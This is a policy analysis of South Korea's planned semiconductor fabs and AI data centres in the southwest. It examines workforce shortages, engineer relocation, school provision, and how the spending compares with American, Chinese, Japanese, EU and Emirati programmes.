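Lee's Pusan briefing lists a national target of 100,000 chip workers, without a date. The previous government had aimed for 150,000 over ten years, so the new target is not especially ambitious. The four fabs would need between an eighth and a quarter of the 100,000, and Yongin, with ten planned fabs, would need far more than Gwangju. The plan also calls for 10,000 robot specialists. Many would have the same degrees in electrical and mechanical engineering as the people who maintain fab equipment, so the two targets draw on some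 of the same students.

South Korea will have fewer of those students. Births fell from about 466,000 in 2008 to 358,000 in 2017, so the number of 18-year-olds will drop by almost a quarter between 2026 and 2035.

### What local schools can deliver by 2030

A technician can start work after a vocational high school or a two-year college, then train at the company for some months. A process engineer usually needs a four-year degree and then a year or two in a fab before working independently. Research staff often have doctorates, which take about ten years from the start of university. Most men also spend around 18 months in military service, often in the middle of their studies.

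The intakes and starting dates in the table come from Jung (2026), *Jeonnam-Gwangju universities launch semiconductor majors ahead of planned tech cluster*. The graduation dates are estimates based on normal course lengths, with no break for military service.

| Programme | Students a year | Start | First graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chonnam National University, new college for chips and energy | 300 | March 2028 | Early 2032 |
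| Chosun University, photonics department converted to chips | Not given | 2027 | Early 2031 |
| Chosun University, chip college (under review) | Not given | 2028 | Early 2032 |
| Donggang University, chip department | 100 | 2028 | Early 2030, if the course takes two years |

Only Donggang's first 100 students could graduate before the first chips are due in June 2030, and their training is mainly for packaging, equipment operation and quality control. By early 2035, Donggang and the new Chonnam college together could produce at most 1,800 graduates, including those who studied energy. That is 15 percent of the lower staffing estimate and 8 percent of the higher one. Existing engineering departments will add to these numbers, but Samsung and SK Hynix will have to recruit nationally for most of the jobs.

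The southwest is also short of practical training. In June, before the fabs were announced, The Korea Times (2026) noted that the area lacked the concentration of chip programmes that Samsung relies on near its existing plants. Maeng Jong-seon, a professor at Chonnam, told a National Assembly forum on 8 July that the southwest had too little public equipment for teaching front-end work, the stage in which a fab makes the wafer. Maeng wants several universities to share a fab. He also wants degree courses tied to a job at a chipmaker, possibly with exemptions from ordinary military service.

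Chonnam opened a clean room for packaging in January, with production machines donated by Amkor. The university plans to invest about $430 million over five years in training and research, Park reports. The Gwangju campus of Korea Polytechnics, a public vocational college, wants to build a 50 billion won "Mini Fab" for front-end work in 2027, but in September it was still seeking approval and funding. A committee of local universities and the education office met for the first time on 30 November to discuss a joint chip training centre, according to Asia News Agency.

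Short courses at the Mini Fab could help more by 2030 than the new degrees, because they can retrain people who already work in factories. But Oh Jun-ho of Gwangju's regional human resources committee warns that existing manufacturers could lose staff to the chip industry, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Gwangsan District of Jeonnam-Gwangju Discusses Company Transition and Talent Development*. A small car parts maker can't match SK Hynix's bonuses, so some of the new jobs will come at the expense of existing companies.

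### What happened in Kumamoto

The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC faced a similar staffing problem in Kumamoto, a largely rural prefecture in southern Japan. It began building its first fab there in April 2022, opened it in February 2024 and started mass production in December 2024, 32 months after construction began. If construction of a Gwangju fab began in April 2028 and mass production took as long to start, the fab would miss the June 2030 target by six months.

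TSMC planned for about 1,700 workers at the first fab. About three in ten were to be experienced staff from the parent companies, roughly 320 from TSMC itself and 200 from its partner Sony, which already made image sensors next door. TSMC also offered new graduates around 280,000 yen a month, well above the usual local starting salary, which put pressure on other employers.

The second fab had more trouble than the first. Kim Sang-mook of the Korea Photonics Technology Institute told the July forum that traffic and infrastructure problems had delayed the start of its construction. In 2025 TSMC's chief executive complained that a drive near the site that used to take 10 to 15 minutes now took almost an hour. For Gwangju, Kim recommends building roads and utilities for all four fabs from the beginning. That would take a lot of public money before either company has committed to the second pair,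 and the state would bear the cost if those fabs were never built.

Kumamoto had advantages that Gwangju lacks. Companies have made chips on its island, Kyushu, since the 1960s, and the equipment maker Tokyo Electron has a large plant nearby. Kumamoto's first fab also makes older types of chip and cost less than a tenth of what each Gwangju fab is supposed to cost. Gwangju will probably need a larger share of experienced staff than Kumamoto did.

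### Will engineers move?

Lee Byung-hun, a professor at Pohang University of Science and Technology, says moving existing engineers is "practically the only way" to bring enough expertise to the new fabs. In a weekend survey by Samsung's largest union, 84 percent of members opposed the Honam project in view of transfers, working conditions and pay (박, 2026, *삼성전자 초기업노조 "조합원 84%, 호남 반도체 투자 반대"*). The union published the result on 13 July as part of its campaign against the plan. Samsung had not offered any transfer terms, so members responded without knowing what they would get for moving.

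The companies may not need many experienced staff from elsewhere at first. The first two fabs would employ between 6,000 and 11,500 people, according to the two estimates. If the ratio is the same as at Kumamoto, 1,800 to 3,500 of them would be experienced staff from elsewhere, or 2 to 3 percent of the more than 100,000 people in the two companies' chip businesses. But these must be people who can start up a production line, and the companies will need the same people at Yongin.

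The companies can afford generous pay. Yoo recalls that Chinese companies recruited Korean engineers in the early 2000s by offering triple salaries, housing and international schools. Paying 3,500 people an extra 100 million won a year each would cost 350 billion won annually, less than SK Hynix earned in half a day in the third quarter. Money is less likely to persuade workers who have a spouse with a career or a child at a good school in Seoul.

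South Korea has tried relocating workers before. Starting in the 2000s, the government moved public agencies to ten "innovation cities". One of them, Naju, is next to Gwangju and has housed the headquarters of the grid company KEPCO since 2014. By the early 2020s about two-thirds of the agencies' staff had moved with their families or were single, and many of the rest lived there alone during the week. President Lee cited these cities in September as a warning, because too few families had come. Samsung may find it even harder to get staff to move, because an engineer who dislikes Gwangju can apply to SK Hynix in Icheon, while few KEPCO employees had such an easy alternative.

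Local recruits may be more likely to stay than people hired from outside the region, some of whom Lee Jong-hwan of Sangmyung University expects to leave after a few years. The Asia Business Daily's *7 Out of 10 Local Youth Say "I Want to Work* reports a survey of 307 Chosun University students and other young people, in which nearly half complained of a lack of jobs related to their degree. The survey did not include people who had already left for Seoul, but it suggests the fabs could keep some graduates in Gwangju. The companies could hire them in 2027 and 2028, train them at Pyeongtaek or Icheon, and send them home when the fabs open. This would reduce the number of older engineers who have to move their families.

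The union wants the project on the agenda for the 2027 wage talks, citing a recent change in labour law that extends bargaining to business decisions affecting working conditions. Samsung has to decide that same year whether to start building in Gwangju on the government's schedule. Engineers' responses to a written offer of a fixed period in Gwangju, a guaranteed right to return and help with housing would give a much better idea of how many will go than another opinion survey.

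### Towns built around companies

In June the government promised "corporate-led high-tech cities" that combine factories and research with housing, schools, health care and culture. Companies would have more freedom to choose and develop the land, and homes would be within 30 minutes of work. Korea Pro's *South Korea puts worker relocation at center of semiconductor, AI strategy* (2026) describes the September review as shifting attention to whether workers and their families will settle permanently. By then the presidential office had set up a unit for strategic investment, according to 뉴스토마토's *이 대통령, 29일 메가프로젝트 3차 점검…정주여건 논의* (2026).

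One Korean precedent is the steelmaker POSCO, which built housing and schools at Pohang and founded the university where Lee Byung-hun teaches. Gwangju needs less than Pohang did, because the air base lies inside a city of 1.4 million people that already has hospitals, shops and apartments. Gwangju's main disadvantages are a smaller choice of jobs for spouses and fewer elite schools for children.

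The regional education office's July plan includes a chip high school, an international school, and early-morning and evening childcare for parents who work shifts, iNews24 reports. Children of relocated employees would also get special admission to selective schools, including those for gifted pupils. Such preferences are sensitive. In Asan, local parents went to court over a Samsung-supported high school that opened in 2014 with about 70 percent of its places reserved for employees' children. If Gwangju's selective schools do not expand, admitting newcomers will leave fewer places for local children. President Lee has said that residents need to believe the new industry will improve their own lives. Adding places would persuade them more easily than dividing up the existing ones, but a new school takes several years to plan and build, so work would have to begin in 2027 for families arriving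 in 2030.

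## How the plan compares with those of other countries

Announced totals for AI programmes are hard to compare because they cover different periods and include spending by different payers. South Korea's $880 billion is larger than the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners announced for Stargate, their American data-centre programme, and nearly four times the European Union's €200 billion InvestAI initiative. But four American cloud companies expect to invest $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 alone, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). At that rate, they would spend $880 billion in about 14 months.

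### Putting the figures on the same basis

Spread over ten years, the Korean plan comes to 135 trillion won, or $88 billion, a year. That is less than half of the roughly $220 billion that Amazon alone expects to invest in 2026, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

Korea compares much better when spending is measured as a share of the economy. The yearly 135 trillion won is about 5 percent of its 2025 output, while the four cloud companies' spending is about 2.4 percent of American output. Samsung's 2,450 trillion won and SK's 2,100 trillion won total 4,550 trillion won, or about 14 percent of output a year. That yearly amount would be nearly half of what the whole country invests in buildings, machines and research, which is a good reason to distrust the total.

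Comparisons between countries also need to separate public and private money. Caixin Global points out that the 800 trillion won for the southwestern fabs exceeds South Korea's 2026 national budget, but this compares many years of company spending with one year of state spending. Spread over ten years, the fabs would cost about 11 percent of that budget annually, and Samsung and SK Hynix are supposed to pay for them.

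The South Korean government's 30 trillion won for chip research comes to $1.3 billion a year, about a seventh of what Japan has promised for chips and AI. Adding the roughly 120 trillion won that chipmakers might deduct from their taxes would bring South Korea's total close to Japan's.

Most of these totals include spending that was planned or pledged before the programmes were announced. Builders were working on Stargate's first site before the programme had a name, and companies had pledged €150 billion of InvestAI's €200 billion the day before the European Commission presented it. South Korea's $880 billion includes relatively little earlier spending of this kind, although Samsung and SK Hynix would probably have built some of the same capacity elsewhere.

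Data centres are best compared by the power already running. The research group Epoch AI, which works from satellite images and permits, tracks 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 20.4 gigawatts including cooling. South Korea hopes to have 18.4 gigawatts in 2035, about as much as all these sites have today, but none of the plan's new data centres is running yet.

Even the power capacity figures for data centers already in operation are estimates. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says about four-fifths of its figures should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. On 6 November it still listed Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the world's largest, but its newer figures put SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee first, with 1,246 megawatts.

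### American companies have already spent the money

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Quartz (2026) puts their total at $413 billion for 2025 and $224 billion for 2024. These figures are actual payments from company accounts, but they cover spending worldwide, and not all of it is for AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, and much of the rest presumably went to things like warehouses.

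Fitzgerald reports that Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September. The companies in the Korean plan have a combined headline figure of $880 billion, most of which they intend to spend but have not yet committed.

The spending is starting to strain the companies' finances. Over the past twelve months, the four had $62.4 billion in free cash flow, 70 percent less than a year before, and only Microsoft's was positive in the third quarter. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13 percent of its market value in a day after its results disappointed investors. The companies still expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a combined $1 trillion.

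In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion over four years. By April 2026, seven American sites with more than 9 gigawatts of planned capacity were under development, and 0.6 gigawatts was running at Abilene, Texas, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Abilene has since reached 824 megawatts of IT power, or about 1.2 gigawatts with cooling, which is the full size planned for the site.

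Abilene took about two and a half years to build, starting in the spring of 2024. GS has allowed just over three years for its first 1.2 gigawatts at Donghae, so builders have already met a shorter timetable. But GS has not yet named a tenant, whereas Abilene had one almost from the start.

Stargate's plans have also changed. OpenAI dropped an expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft took 900 megawatts on adjacent land. If one of SK's prospective tenants in Korea withdrew, a different customer could likewise take the capacity.

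At least three of the sites are getting their own gas plants so they don't have to wait for the grid. In November, Texas approved 2,582 megawatts of gas engines for the campus in Shackelford County. The earlier permit had covered less than half of what the campus needs. *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026) describes the campus as well under construction. It would be much harder for Korean builders to rely on their own gas plants, because South Korea imports nearly all its gas.

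*OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI leased a further campus from SoftBank's energy subsidiary in August. At 10 gigawatts, the campus is larger than the whole first phase in Korea, though it is still a long way from being a running data centre.

The American government's main chip programme is much smaller than South Korea's plan. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion, including $39 billion to help build factories, plus a tax credit that Congress raised from 25 to 35 percent in 2025. The Taiwanese company TSMC has made chips at its first Arizona factory since late 2024. The government converted Intel's grants into a stake of about 10 percent in the company.

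The US government also supported Korean companies. It awarded SK Hynix up to $458 million for a packaging plant in Indiana, and Samsung was in line for $6.4 billion for its plant in Taylor, Texas. When Samsung reduced its investment there, the US government cut the grant to $4.7 billion. It also pays the grants only as companies reach agreed milestones. The Korean announcement does not give the Korean government a similar way to respond if a company builds less than it promised.

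### China has the electricity but not the processors

China's central government supports chipmakers through a national investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, which has raised about 690 billion yuan (nearly $100 billion) in three rounds since 2014. The latest and largest round, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan. The Korean fabs are expected to cost more than five times as much as all three rounds raised, but the amounts aren't directly comparable because the fund buys shares in companies that also borrow and invest their own money.

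Chinese internet companies spend far less than American ones. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan over three years, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly planned to spend 160 billion yuan in 2026. Together these come to about $40 billion a year, less than a fifth of Amazon's spending.

The clearest example of China's difficulty is Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its size by counting the cooling units visible in satellite images, because the heat a building can remove limits how much power its processors can use. The four buildings equipped for AI could support 286 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the running capacity at 170 megawatts, because one building has not opened and about a quarter of the racks in the area are empty.

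Huawei's chip sales suggest that the Horinger site has around 113,000 processors. Cottier and Bye estimate that these match the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, an older Nvidia processor that researchers use as a common unit, or about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's latest figure for Colossus 2 is 1.475 million H100s, which would lower the share to 5.5 percent. Based on Cottier and Bye's range of estimates for Horinger, the share could be anywhere from 2 to 10 percent.

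Cottier and Bye found only two other sites in China that are probably as large as Horinger or slightly larger.

Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much computing power per megawatt as Horinger. American export controls keep Huawei from using the best chip factories, so its processors are slower and less efficient. It also makes fewer of them. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

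South Korea can buy American processors that China cannot. If Amazon equipped SK's first 100 megawatts at Ulsan the way it has equipped New Carlisle, the site would have about as much computing power as Horinger in China has today. For the data centres, access to American chips is therefore worth more to Korea than another few gigawatts of planned capacity.

### Public money in Japan, few buildings in Europe

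Japan's approach is almost the opposite of Korea's because it relies heavily on public money. In November 2024 its government promised more than 10 trillion yen, about $65 billion, for chips and AI by fiscal 2030. The largest single investment is in Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make state-of-the-art processors in Hokkaido. The state plans to give it about 2.9 trillion yen by March 2028, while private shareholders have contributed only a small fraction of that.

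Japan's Rapidus has run a pilot line since April 2025 and aims to start mass production in 2027. It has never made chips commercially and has few customers, so its fab would not exist without state support. Samsung and SK Hynix, by contrast, have decades of experience and record profits. The Japanese government risks losing taxpayers' money on a factory that doesn't work, while the Korean government mainly risks building roads and pipelines for factories that open late.

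Japan also competes more directly with the Korean plan. It has offered the American company Micron up to 500 billion yen, about a third of the cost, towards an HBM plant in Hiroshima.

The EU launched InvestAI in February 2025. Besides the companies' €150 billion, it includes €50 billion of public money, of which €20 billion is for four or five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced processors each. At 3 kilowatts per processor, five gigafactories would need 1.5 gigawatts, less than a fifth of Korea's first phase. The EU had received 76 proposals by June 2025 but had not chosen a site by January 2026, so a gigafactory is very unlikely to be running yet.

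The EU's experience shows how hard chip production targets can be to meet, even with large subsidies. Its Chips Act of 2023 aimed for 20 percent of world production by 2030. By 2025, the EU's own auditors had called that very unlikely, and Intel had cancelled a €30 billion fab at Magdeburg that it could no longer afford, although Germany had offered nearly €10 billion for it.

### War changes the plan in Abu Dhabi

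In May 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest AI site planned outside the United States (*UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). The Emirati company G42 leads the project. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is to cost $30 billion.

Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states in early 2026, after American and Israeli strikes, and damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the rest of the campus will probably become a network of sites across the country, some underground. G42 says work is going ahead as planned.

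The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE are due by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* showed nothing running on 23 November and estimated that the first 200 megawatts would start in December and the full gigawatt in January 2028. But its latest image of the site is a year old and predates the war, so neither estimate is very reliable.

The Korean data centres would be spread over several regions from the beginning, which would limit the damage from an attack. The country's memory production is more exposed, because most of it is in one province within range of North Korean missiles. The Korean government rarely gives this as a reason to build in the southwest, though it may be a better reason than several it does give.

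### The programmes side by side

The table spreads each total evenly over its planned period, or over an assumed five years for the latest Chinese fund, which has no spending schedule. The dates in brackets show when each figure was announced or estimated.

| Programme | $ billion a year | Share of 2025 output | Main payer | Built or running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: the $880 billion | 88 (June 2026) | 5% | Companies | No new data centre running, no southwestern fab begun (December 2026) |
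| US: four cloud companies | 720–740 (October 2026) | 2.4% | Companies | 2.3 GW at three of their largest AI sites (November 2026) |
| US: Stargate | 125 (January 2025) | 0.4% | Companies | 0.8 GW (November 2026) |
| US: CHIPS Act | 11 (August 2022) | 0.03% | State | TSMC's first Arizona fab (late 2024) |
| China: latest Big Fund round | 10 (May 2024) | 0.05% | State | Earlier rounds helped pay for working fabs |
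| China: Alibaba and ByteDance | 40 (February and December 2025) | 0.2% | Companies | No reliable total |
| China: Huawei at Horinger | 2 (November 2026) | 0.01% | Company | 0.17 GW (November 2026) |
| Japan: chip and AI aid | 9 (November 2024) | 0.2% | State | Rapidus pilot line (April 2025) |
| EU: InvestAI | €200 billion in all, no end date (February 2025) | – | Companies, one quarter public | No large site chosen (January 2026) |
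| UAE: first gigawatt | 12 (September 2026) | 2% | G42 and partners | 0 GW (November 2026) |

Some rows overlap. For example, part of Microsoft's spending goes on computing for OpenAI. South Korea's lead in the third column depends on the companies keeping their promises, whereas the American figure of 2.4 percent is mostly money already spent.

### Korea sells to the programmes it competes with

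The other programmes mostly buy memory, the product Korea's plan depends on. TrendForce puts memory at 47 percent of cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. If that share holds for the four American companies, they will spend about $340 billion on memory this year. Samsung and SK Hynix, which have two-thirds of the DRAM market, might receive more than $200 billion of that, over twice what Korea's plan would cost in an average year.

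This is why the Korean companies have cash while their customers are running short of it. Samsung's free cash flow in the second quarter was nearly as much as the four American companies' combined free cash flow over twelve months.

The same connection makes the plan fragile. If the American companies cut their spending, Samsung and SK Hynix would lose income to fund the fabs, and SK would lose prospective tenants for its data centres at the same time.

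The Samsung and SK groups account for more than four-fifths of the $880 billion, including money that SK hopes to raise from others. Both groups earn most of their profit from memory chips, whereas Amazon can use its retail business, and Google its advertising business, to support their data centres in a bad year.

Korea also lacks a cloud company as large as the American ones. When Amazon opens a data centre, it already has millions of cloud customers and can move their work to wherever it has room, whereas SK has to find a tenant for each site. Naver runs a cloud business, but Amazon's investment in the third quarter alone was about ten times Naver's annual sales. A Korean company could grow into a large cloud provider by serving Korean manufacturers, but not by 2029.

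### Whether chips and buildings make an AI power

President Lee has promised to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Whether this is plausible depends on how AI power is defined.

Korea is already close to having something other countries cannot do without, which is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). China's Huawei, for example, can design processors but can't build many because it doesn't have enough HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026. Taiwan has a similar position in processors and the Netherlands in lithography machines, and neither has a leading language model.

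This argument has two weaknesses. Seoul does not fully control its leverage, because US export rules also cover Korean HBM and largely determine whether it can be sold to China. That leverage could also weaken, since Epoch AI expects the HBM gap to shrink to 11-fold by 2028 as Chinese production grows. Still, the fabs would help Korea keep its market share, so the plan supports this part of the leadership claim better than the others.

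How the plan would produce leading AI models is much less clear. The companies that make the best models often use buildings or processors that other companies own. Anthropic uses Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, and OpenAI uses Oracle's processors at Abilene. Indiana has the second-largest running AI data centre in the world but has not become a centre of AI research. If American companies rent most of SK's data centre space, Korea will be in much the same position.

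Money does not guarantee a good model either. Meta was already one of the biggest spenders when its Llama 4 disappointed developers in 2025. In 2023, a research institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, which was briefly the best-rated openly available model, but the institute then fell behind. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have stayed fairly close to the American leaders with much less computing power. A lot of that is due to skilled researchers and good training data, which a construction programme does not provide.

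Computing power still matters, which is the government's best argument. The Chinese companies themselves complain about a shortage of processors. A tenth of Korea's first phase would be 840 megawatts, about as much as Stargate has at Abilene today. If the government could secure that much for Korean developers, they could train models on a scale that no Korean company can afford now. The leaders will have more by 2029, since Epoch AI expects five American sites to pass 1,500 megawatts by the end of 2028, but Korean developers could at least compete with them.

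Current public support is far below that level. The 2027 budget proposal included 10,000 processors for Korean AI. If they were Nvidia B200s, each about as powerful as 2.5 H100s, they would have less than a third of Horinger's computing power and under 2 percent of Colossus 2's.

The government's programme to develop AI models also has a more modest aim than the slogan suggests. It began in 2025 with five teams and kept three in January 2026: LG's research institute, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. The goal was to reach 95 percent of the performance of the best recent foreign models. That is sensible for a country that wants an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers, but a team that reached the goal would still be behind those models.

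A shortage of AI specialists may limit South Korea more than a shortage of processors. In 2024 the country lost more AI specialists to other countries than it attracted, and the memory-chip boom could make hiring even harder. SK Hynix's bonus pool for the third quarter alone comes to more than 200 million won per employee, and few AI start-ups can match that when recruiting talented young engineers.

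Leadership is most open in physical AI. No country has a robot model as dominant as the best language models, so Korea's factory data could be a bigger advantage there than in language models, if companies agree to share it. For now, Korea's strongest claim to be an AI power rests on the memory chips it sells to other countries.
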